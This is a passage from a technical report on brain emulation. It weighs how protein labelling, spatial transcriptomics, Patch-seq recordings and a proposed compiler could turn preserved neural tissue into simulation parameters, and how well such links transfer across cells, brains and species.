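| Neurons it can trace | All, using a general protein stain | Those that took up the viruses |
| Tracing accuracy | 92.8 per cent of links, without manual correction | Error-free distance 8 times that of a single marker |
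| The brain's own proteins, per sample | Usually one or two | Five |

### Receptors on the fly's motion detectors

The best evidence that transmitter and wiring data leave out something important comes from T4 neurons, which Lappalainen's models identified as motion detectors. For *Mapping of multiple neurotransmitter receptor subtypes and distinct protein complexes* (2024), Sanfilippo, Kim and colleagues edited the genes for 11 receptor subunits so that flies made each one with a small tag attached. They then expanded the brains, stained for the tags, and mapped seven of the subunits on motion-sensing neurons.

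Receptor subunits for the same transmitter were in different places on T4's dendrites. The GABA receptor subunit Rdl was concentrated near the base, where three types of GABA neuron connect, while two others, Lcch3 and CG8916, were more common at the tips. One acetylcholine receptor subunit was in the middle of the dendrite and two others were at the far end. Where two of these subunits overlapped, the team labelled both in the same neuron and found them at different synapses. A model that gives every acetylcholine synapse on T4 the same response time would therefore probably be wrong.

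The pattern was also highly regular from one neuron to the next. Sanfilippo and colleagues compared their receptor maps with connectomes from other flies, and the receptors generally sat where the matching inputs arrive. For this part of the fly brain, researchers could therefore measure the receptors once and enter them in a reference table, provided the table listed them by pair of connected cell types. The study makes a strong case for labelling proteins to discover the rules for where receptors sit, but a weaker one for labelling them again in every brain.

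### How many rounds 100 proteins would take

In 2024, *Multiplexed expansion revealing for imaging multiprotein nanostructures in healthy and diseased brain* reported antibody images of 23 proteins in a single specimen from mice with a model of Alzheimer's disease, and of 20 synaptic proteins in healthy mouse cortex. The team stained the expanded tissue, imaged it, stripped the antibodies and repeated the cycle. According to MIT News (2025), a researcher had to fine-tune every step to keep the tissue intact and the signals bright. Images from different rounds aligned with a median error of 39 nanometres. Tavakoli and colleagues measured about 140 nanometres between the dense structures on the two sides of a synapse, so this alignment is good enough to assign a protein to one side or the other.

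*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the short summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, lists molecular annotation of "e.g., 100 molecules" among projects that would cost upwards of $1 million. At four colours a round, that takes:

100 proteins ÷ 4 colours = 25 rounds

In practice it would take more rounds. Payne and colleagues used seven rounds with up to six targets in each, and restained one barcode protein every time to align the images. If one of four colours is used for alignment, each round adds only three new proteins, so a hundred proteins, including the alignment protein, would take 33 rounds.

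Every round also risks losing material. Suppose, for illustration, that each stripping removes 2 per cent of the remaining target proteins. After the 24 strippings that precede the twenty-fifth round, about 62 per cent (0.98²⁴) of those proteins would be left. At 5 per cent per stripping, only 29 per cent would be. A protein stained late would look scarcer than it was unless the laboratory measured the loss and corrected for it.

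For a small block of tissue, 25 to 33 rounds seems achievable with some development, but a whole brain would take far too long on one microscope. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, and LICONN took 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of one cubic millimetre in a single colour. At that rate, one microscope would need about 390 years for a single pass. Twenty-five passes would take almost 10,000 years, even if the microscope recorded four colours in the time it now takes to record one. A thousand microscopes would cut this to about a decade. Coarser imaging would shorten it further, since tissue expanded fivefold has about one thirty-third the volume of tissue expanded sixteenfold.

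Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, compared electron microscopy with expansion methods and concluded that mouse connectomes could soon be feasible, while human ones are further off. Their comparison covers mapping the wiring, and dozens of rounds of staining would add to that work.

### Presence, amount and working state

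Staining a protein reliably depends on having a good antibody for it. Micheva and colleagues could not find a suitable one for GluN2A, a major NMDA receptor subunit, so synapses that seemed to lack NMDA receptors may have had ones containing GluN2A. They also found synapses with GluN2B but no GluN1, although a working NMDA receptor needs GluN1. They suspect that the label missed GluN1 because a synapse has so few NMDA receptors, perhaps 10 to 20 by the estimates that *ORANGE* cites. Sanfilippo and colleagues used gene editing partly because antibodies are hard to make against proteins that cross the membrane several times, as receptors do. The heat and detergent used in expansion also destroy some epitopes.

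Even a reliable label can mark a receptor that is not in use. Spangler, Matsui and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AMPA and NMDA receptors at mouse brain hippocampal synapses by cryo-ET*, located individual receptors in mouse tissue using antibody fragments carrying gold particles. Most AMPA receptors were in dense clusters at the synapse, but some receptors lay outside it, and others were inside vesicles that the cell had drawn in from its surface. A receptor in such a vesicle cannot respond to transmitter released outside the cell, yet a researcher using a light microscope with 50-nanometre resolution could easily count it as part of the synapse.

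The amount of receptor is still only one of the quantities that a model needs. The peak current through one kind of receptor is roughly

I = N × p × i

where N is the number of receptors that the transmitter reaches, p is the chance that each one is open at the peak, and i is the current through an open one. A calibrated antibody signal estimates N. Phosphorylation of the AMPA receptor at S845 changes p, and at S831 it changes i. For example, take two synapses that each have 60 receptors passing 1 picoampere when open. If p is 0.5 at one synapse and 0.7 at the other, the currents are 30 and 42 picoamperes, while an ordinary antibody against the receptor shows two identical synapses.

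Antibodies that bind only the modified form of a protein could reveal some of these states. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled acetylated tubulin, a structural protein carrying a small chemical group, so at least one such modification survives expansion. Phosphate groups on receptors might not survive it, though, and each site would need its own antibody and its own place in a staining round. *Proteomics and synaptome mapping to uncover diversity in excitatory synapses* (Kaizuka, 2026) describes how proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins, detects changes in modifications. But proteomics pools material from many synapses, so it gives an average, whereas an emulation needs a value for each synapse.

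### What preservation keeps

Tavakoli's mice were alive and anaesthetised when perfusion began, and they received two minutes of saline before the fixative. Few human brains would reach a laboratory in that condition. The results show what prompt fixation can preserve, but not what remains after hours without blood flow.

Proteins survive prompt fixation well enough for dozens of antibodies to bind them, but their arrangement may change. *The molecular infrastructure of glutamatergic synapses in the mammalian forebrain*, a 2025 study of fresh mouse synapses prepared without chemical fixation or metal stains, did not consistently find extra protein packed against the receiving membrane. The postsynaptic density that anatomists measure in fixed tissue could therefore be partly a product of the preparation. It correlates with receptor counts, so it can still be a useful measure, but the correlation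 might not hold in a brain preserved differently.

Some small molecules also survive. Micheva and colleagues stained for GABA itself, which has a chemical group that fixatives can bind. Molecules without such a group probably wash out, especially in the hot detergent that expansion requires. RNA can survive too, and there are already methods for reading it in swollen gels.

Ion gradients do not last, because the pumps that maintain them need energy. When it runs out, sodium, potassium and chloride drift towards equal concentrations on both sides of the membrane. A model could probably use standard values for sodium and potassium. Chloride is harder, because its concentration inside a cell can differ between cells and helps determine whether GABA excites or inhibits them. Staining for the proteins that transport chloride might provide an estimate of that concentration.

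Phosphorylation is probably the protein state most vulnerable to delays in fixation. The enzymes that add and remove phosphate groups keep working after the heart stops, so a brain fixed an hour later may preserve the chemistry of oxygen starvation instead of its chemistry in life.

### Which proteins, and how many

A single synapse contains thousands of distinct proteins, according to *Molecular Physiology of the Neuronal Synapse*, a 2026 review, so no laboratory could stain for all of them. The review describes synapses as differing mainly in the amounts of the proteins they share, particularly glutamate receptors and the proteins that regulate them. If so, labelling a small set of proteins might be enough, but laboratories would need to measure the amount of each one accurately.

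A list of every receptor and channel would be long. Mice and humans have about 100 genes for receptor subunits, and Sandberg and Bostrom counted at least 143 for voltage-gated ion channels. Labelling these roughly 243 proteins would take about 61 rounds at four colours each, not counting phosphorylation sites.

Redundancy among the proteins could shorten the list. The six receptor subunits in Micheva's panel fell into three pairs whose levels tended to vary together, so one antibody per pair might capture much of the variation. A very small panel can also detect the effects of an animal's experience. *Experience modifies the synaptome architecture in the developing and adult mouse brain*, published in November 2026, sorted synapses into 37 subtypes using two scaffold proteins. But a panel that detects these effects may still not be enough to predict how a synapse or neuron will respond.

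An experiment could settle how many proteins the panel needs. Researchers would record how neurons and synapses respond, stain the same tissue for as many proteins as possible, and use the stains to predict the responses, dropping proteins one at a time until the predictions got worse. The answer would probably differ between synapses and whole cells. A handful of receptors and scaffolds might predict a synapse's strength, while a neuron's excitability depends on channels across its whole membrane. Neither PRISM nor Micheva's panel included any voltage-gated channels, so neither could have detected the difference in sodium conductance that Daou and Margoliash inferred between individual finches.

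## The case for pairing gene and protein maps with recordings

Researchers could learn how to turn a map of genes and proteins into a model's parameters by recording living neurons and then measuring the molecules in the same cells.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested reading a neuron's functional type from its mRNA, but this first required large studies of all kinds of neurons to establish how the two are linked. Researchers can now map RNA in tissue and pair it with recordings, and they have large datasets for the mouse.

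### Reading genes in place

Spatial transcriptomics measures which genes' RNA is present, and where, in a slice of tissue. In one widely used version, MERFISH, which Xiaowei Zhuang's laboratory at Harvard introduced in 2015, each gene has a binary code that a microscope reads over successive images:

1. Assign each gene a word of 16 binary digits.
2. Soak the tissue in probes that bind to the genes' RNA. Each gene's probes carry a tag for every position where its word has a 1.
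3. Add a fluorescent label that sticks to the tag for the first position, photograph the tissue, and remove the fluorescence.
4. Repeat for the other 15 positions.
5. Follow each spot through the 16 images. An RNA molecule lights up in some and stays dark in others, and the sequence spells out the gene's word.

Sixteen binary digits allow 65,536 words, but if every word stood for a gene, a single misread digit would identify the wrong gene. The error-correcting version uses only words with exactly four 1s, chosen so that any two differ in at least four positions. The largest such set has 140 words, enough for 140 genes. For example, 1111000000000000 and 1100110000000000 differ in four positions. If the microscope misses the fourth 1 in the first word, the result is one digit away from the correct word and three away from the other, so software can correct the error.

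Antibody staining is much less efficient because each protein needs its own colour in one of the rounds. The MERFISH code works because RNA molecules are usually sparse enough to appear as separate spots, but proteins are crowded together in a synapse, so their spots would overlap.

In 2023, researchers published MERFISH atlases of the whole mouse brain. The largest covered about 10 million cells with a panel of more than 1,100 genes, and sorted them into more than 5,000 clusters. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* had earlier found that the broad organisation of cell types there is conserved from mouse to marmoset and human. But a MERFISH atlas contains no recordings, so it cannot by itself show how a gene's expression level affects firing.

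### Recording a neuron and then sequencing it

Patch-seq links gene expression to electrical behavior one cell at a time. A researcher seals a glass pipette onto a living neuron, usually in a brain slice, injects steps of current and records the voltage. The researcher then draws the cell's contents into the pipette and sequences the RNA. A dye that enters the cell during the recording can reveal its shape afterwards.

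Neuron shape also offers a way to join gene data to a connectome. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gamlin and colleagues that predicted the gene-expression types of one family of inhibitory neurons in a connectome of the mouse visual cortex. This method gives each traced neuron a likely type, but not its own RNA levels.

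Gene expression clearly correlates with electrical behaviour across cell types. *Transcriptomic correlates of neuron electrophysiological diversity* (Tripathy, Toker and colleagues, 2017) compared 34 types of neuron and found 420 genes whose expression correlated with at least one of 11 electrical properties. Models trained on those types also had some success with 12 types from a separate collection.

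In *Single-neuron models linking electrophysiology, morphology, and transcriptomics across cortical cell types* (2022), Nandi, Chartrand and colleagues fitted detailed models to the recordings and shapes of 230 neurons from the mouse visual cortex and nearby areas, without using gene data. In the fitted models, the conductance of a potassium channel called Kv3.1 increased from Vip to Sst to Pvalb neurons, three families of inhibitory cell named after marker genes. RNA levels for the channel followed the same order. However, the RNA came from different cells than the recordings did, so the comparison could not show whether expression predicts differences between cells of the same type.

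Patch-seq allows a more direct test. In *Combined statistical-biophysical modeling links ion channel genes to physiology*, Bernaerts, Deistler and colleagues (2025) used data from 955 neurons in the mouse motor cortex. They fitted a model with 13 adjustable parameters to each neuron's response to a 300 pA current, then tried to predict those parameters from the expression of ion channel and marker genes. A linear model that selected about 25 genes explained 17 per cent of the variation in the parameters, and a nonlinear model did no better.

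Accuracy varied a lot between parameters. Gene expression predicted the conductance of one potassium channel, Kv3.1, relatively well and that of another poorly. The best-predicted parameter was one Bernaerts and colleagues had added to reduce a mismatch between their model and real neurons. It changes how fast certain channels open and close, so it may stand in for biology that the model lacks.

The predictions distinguished families much better than the finer types within them. A classifier using the predicted parameters identified a cell's family 75 per cent of the time but its type only 26 per cent. Parameters fitted directly to the recordings gave almost the same results, 75.4 and 24.6 per cent, so predicting from gene expression does not fully explain the difficulty with types. Types within a family often behave alike. *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor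 cortex*, which examined more than 1,300 neurons, describes a continuum of shapes and electrical properties within each family.

A newer method does somewhat better, though it predicts measured electrical features, such as the resting voltage, rather than the parameters of a model. In *Language as the Interface*, Shen, Gao and Lei (2026) used the same language model to turn descriptions of genes and lists of electrical measurements into numbers, then trained a small network to match the two. Predictions correlated with measurements at 0.52 in the mouse visual cortex and 0.53 in the motor cortex, which corresponds to roughly 27 or 28 per cent of the variation.

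These percentages all combine variation within cell types with the large differences between families, so the share explained among cells of one type is probably smaller. That smaller share matters most for emulation, because a reference table can already supply the average for each type. A larger dataset may not be enough to raise it. When Bernaerts and colleagues applied their method to 4,107 neurons from the visual cortex, it still performed poorly on the finer types. They suggest that noise in single-cell RNA measurements may be one reason.

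### Where the channels sit

RNA from the cell body gives at best an estimate of how much channel protein a neuron makes. The neuron then transports the protein, anchors it in the membrane and eventually recycles it. The neuron also sends some mRNA into its dendrites and makes protein there. Two neurons with the same RNA counts could therefore have different numbers of channels on their dendrites.

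Recordings from the cell body also leave much of this undetermined. Nandi and colleagues compared their models, which had voltage-gated channels along the dendrites and the start of the axon, with simpler ones that had them only around the cell body. Both kinds matched the recordings about equally well, but with different conductances. A program trained on RNA paired with recordings from the cell body could learn to predict the cell's response to an injected current and still be wrong about how the cell combines thousands of inputs on its branches.

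Nandi and colleagues' simulations show why it matters where channels sit on a neuron. Their models of deep pyramidal neurons, a type of excitatory cell, had more h-channels along the dendrites than their models of shallower ones. Moving an input from the cell body out to a dendrite changed the size and timing of the response less in the deep cells than in the shallower ones. Protein labels could show where the channels are, so the most useful training data would combine these labels with RNA and recordings from the dendrites.

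### Different conductances, same activity

Even good recordings may fit many different models of the cell or circuit that produced them. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the crab's rhythm-generating circuit. Widely different combinations of conductances and synaptic strengths produced nearly indistinguishable activity. Achard and De Schutter (2006), in *Complex Parameter Landscape for a Complex Neuron Model*, produced 20 very different models of a single Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum. The models' responses to injected current matched in fine detail.

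Sandberg and Bostrom concluded from Achard and De Schutter's work that a project may not need to measure every conductance if many sets of conductances give the same activity. But they also noted that the workable sets lie on relatively isolated surfaces in the space of possible values, so a model with values off these surfaces performs badly.

A toy example shows how both can be true. Suppose a neuron fires normally only when two of its conductances, x and y, multiply to 16. One normal cell has x = 2 and y = 8, and another has x = 8 and y = 2. If a laboratory measures x = 2 in a normal cell, it can calculate that y is 8, which saves a measurement. But averaging the two cells gives x = 5 and y = 5, whose product is 25, so a model with those values won't fire normally even though both real cells do.

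The number of conductance sets that fit also depends on how many conditions the model has to match. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* notes that crab circuits with similar normal rhythms break down in different ways at extreme temperatures. An emulation would have to respond to new situations as the original brain would, so a set of conductances that fits one recording may not be good enough.

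Some quantities can probably be less precise than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025) found that, in models of the same crab circuit, the rhythm tolerated changes in synaptic conductances better than changes in the cells' intrinsic conductances. If this holds in the cortex, errors in ion channels would do more damage than proportionally equal errors in synaptic strength. But a small circuit that produces a steady rhythm is a poor guide to memory, which may depend on the exact strengths of many synapses.

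The ambiguity also affects efforts to predict a neuron's parameters from gene expression. Bernaerts and colleagues estimated a range of plausible parameters for each neuron, then used the single most probable set as the target for their gene model. If several sets fit a cell about equally well, the choice between them adds noise to the target, which may be part of why the genes explained only 17 per cent of the variation. The ambiguity is limited, though. Nandi and colleagues kept the 40 best models for each neuron, which performed about equally well on new stimuli, and conductances varied less among those 40 than across a whole family.

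### Recording part of a network

A connectome can reduce the ambiguity, because the activity of recorded neurons constrains the neurons they connect to. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) tested this in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, using pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a "teacher" network stood in for the brain, and a "student" network had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest.

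When the wiring was known, recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance, but prediction failed without the wiring. The minimum number to record depended on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns it combines, and not on the size of the network. If a million neurons mostly rise and fall together in ten patterns, recording a modest sample could be enough to predict much of the others' activity. Two of the teacher networks used real fruit fly wiring, one from a larva's movement circuit and the other from an adult's circuit for sense of direction.

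This is encouraging for animals that researchers can record before preserving the brain. It helps much less with a brain already in storage, which can no longer be recorded. The student also had the correct wiring and, apart from the unknown properties, worked in the same way as the teacher. A model of a real brain would have errors in both its wiring and the way it works. A whole brain doing many different things may also have far more independent patterns than a circuit that tracks direction.

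### The proposed compiler

A March 2026 proposal by Kording and colleagues gives the most detailed plan for learning the link. They call the system an ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler, after the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. It would take in a preserved tissue's wiring, cell shapes and molecular markers, along with information about context. It would then output parameters for each synapse and each compartment of a neuron: conductances, how fast responses rise and fall, how synapses change with use, and how much random noise to expect.

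These would be effective parameters that summarise the combined effect of details the scan did not resolve. Researchers would judge them by how well they predict activity. The compiler would not have to recover every true channel density, so the ambiguity in conductances would be less of an obstacle.

The compiler would give each parameter as a range of possible values with probabilities, because synapses that look alike can behave differently. The probabilities should be well calibrated, so that if the compiler gives 80 per cent ranges for 1,000 synapses, about 800 of the measured strengths fall inside them. The ranges should also be narrow enough to be useful for simulating a particular brain, since even very wide ranges can be well calibrated. Finally, the compiler would have to preserve the relationships between parameters. In the toy example, drawing x and y independently from the two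 working cells would fail half the time, by giving either x = 2 and y = 2 or x = 8 and y = 8.

A fixed brain does not show which neuromodulators were acting at each moment. Kording and colleagues would handle this by training the compiler on tissue in several modulatory conditions, so that it could output how its parameters shift between conditions.

They propose tests at three levels, with targets that the field would agree in advance:

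| Level | What the compiler must predict | Conditions kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | Size and timing of responses, short-term changes, random release | Drugs and other changes to transmitter release |
| Cell | Firing at different input currents, responses below threshold, adaptation | New cell types and drugs that act on ion channels |
| Circuit | Changes in the activity of a population of neurons | New interventions, such as activating cells with light |

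The main difficulty is collecting the training data, because researchers would have to record how a piece of tissue responds to controlled interventions, then image the molecules and structure of the same piece. Kording and colleagues estimate that useful generalisation would need data on hundreds of classes and states of synapses and cells, each under several conditions. As a rough illustration, 50 examples of each of 300 classes under each of five conditions would require 75,000 paired measurements, about 18 times the number of neurons in the larger of Bernaerts and colleagues' two datasets.

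Kording and colleagues argue that this is demanding but feasible, because the compiler needs recordings only of components such as synapses and stretches of dendrite. Once trained, it could process any amount of imaged tissue. The argument depends on components behaving in much the same way wherever they occur. If a synapse's behaviour depends heavily on its surroundings, researchers could need to sample well over a few hundred classes.

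The paired datasets that the proposal requires did not exist when it was published. Zanichelli and colleagues had found in 2025 that datasets aligning structure and function from the same individual were exceptionally rare, and that the connectomes in them often lacked molecular annotation. However, Holler's team had already matched recordings to synapse size, and Vardalaki and colleagues have since published Patch2MAP, which combines electrical recording with protein imaging in the same neuron. These are early results for parts of the process, and neither turns a scan into a working circuit.

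For a first full test, Kording and colleagues suggest the retina, where experimenters can control the light going in and record the spikes coming out. They accept that the programme fails if the method does not work even there. Success in the retina, they say, would still leave open how to capture protein states and how small errors in local parameters would add up across a brain. They expect to need some recalibration against large-scale measurements, such as average activity. For a preserved human brain, those measurements would have to be taken while the person was alive.

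### Whether the link holds in another brain

This approach depends entirely on whether a link learned in animals, or in small pieces of human tissue, transfers to a person whose neurons nobody has recorded. Shen and colleagues tested transfer between regions and species by training on one dataset and predicting another without retraining. The last column below gives the square of the retained correlation, which is roughly the share of the explained variation that remains after transfer.

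| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation retained | Explained variation retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex | Mouse motor cortex | About 70% | About 49% |
| Mouse visual cortex | Human cortex, all cells | 47% | About 22% |
| Mouse visual cortex | Human cortex, fresh slices only | 58% | About 34% |
| Human cortex | Mouse cortex | 63% | About 40% |

The link does partly transfer from mouse to human, since 18 of 25 electrical features carried over better than chance. But the starting accuracy was modest, so a loss of this size matters. A correlation of 0.52 that fell to 47 per cent of its value would be about 0.24, which would explain about 6 per cent of the variation. Part of the loss comes from how the tissue was prepared rather than from the species. Of the 704 human cells, 457 came from cultured slices, and the results were better for fresh slices.

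A few human recordings may improve the predictions. Shen and colleagues found that 20 paired cells were enough to get most of the benefit of recalibrating them. Schwider and Ramezani (2026), in *Cross-Species Transfer Learning for Electrophysiology-to-Transcriptomics Mapping in Cortical GABAergic Interneurons*, worked in the opposite direction, predicting a neuron's family from its firing. Training on 3,699 mouse cells and then adapting to 506 human ones gave unstable results, but training on both species together and then fine-tuning on the human cells improved the human predictions.

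Transfer between individuals of one species is a separate question and matters more for emulation. Shen and colleagues tested their method within each dataset, balancing cell types between the training and test cells. This shows that the method can predict new cells, but not that it can predict how one animal's cells differ from another's. The finches' song neurons, which differ mostly between birds, would be a demanding test. If their rapid response to delayed feedback came from moving or modifying existing proteins, an RNA map might miss it.

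Human data are scarcest for deep brain regions. The human cells in both transfer studies were inhibitory neurons from the cortex. *Human neocortical glutamatergic neurons revealed through multimodal profiling* extends Patch-seq to excitatory neurons and, together with spatial transcriptomics, covers 39 of 42 gene-expression types. But living human tissue comes mainly from surgery, and surgeons rarely remove healthy tissue from deep regions such as the thalamus or brainstem. For those regions, an emulation would have to rely largely on a link learned in other species, with few human recordings to check it.
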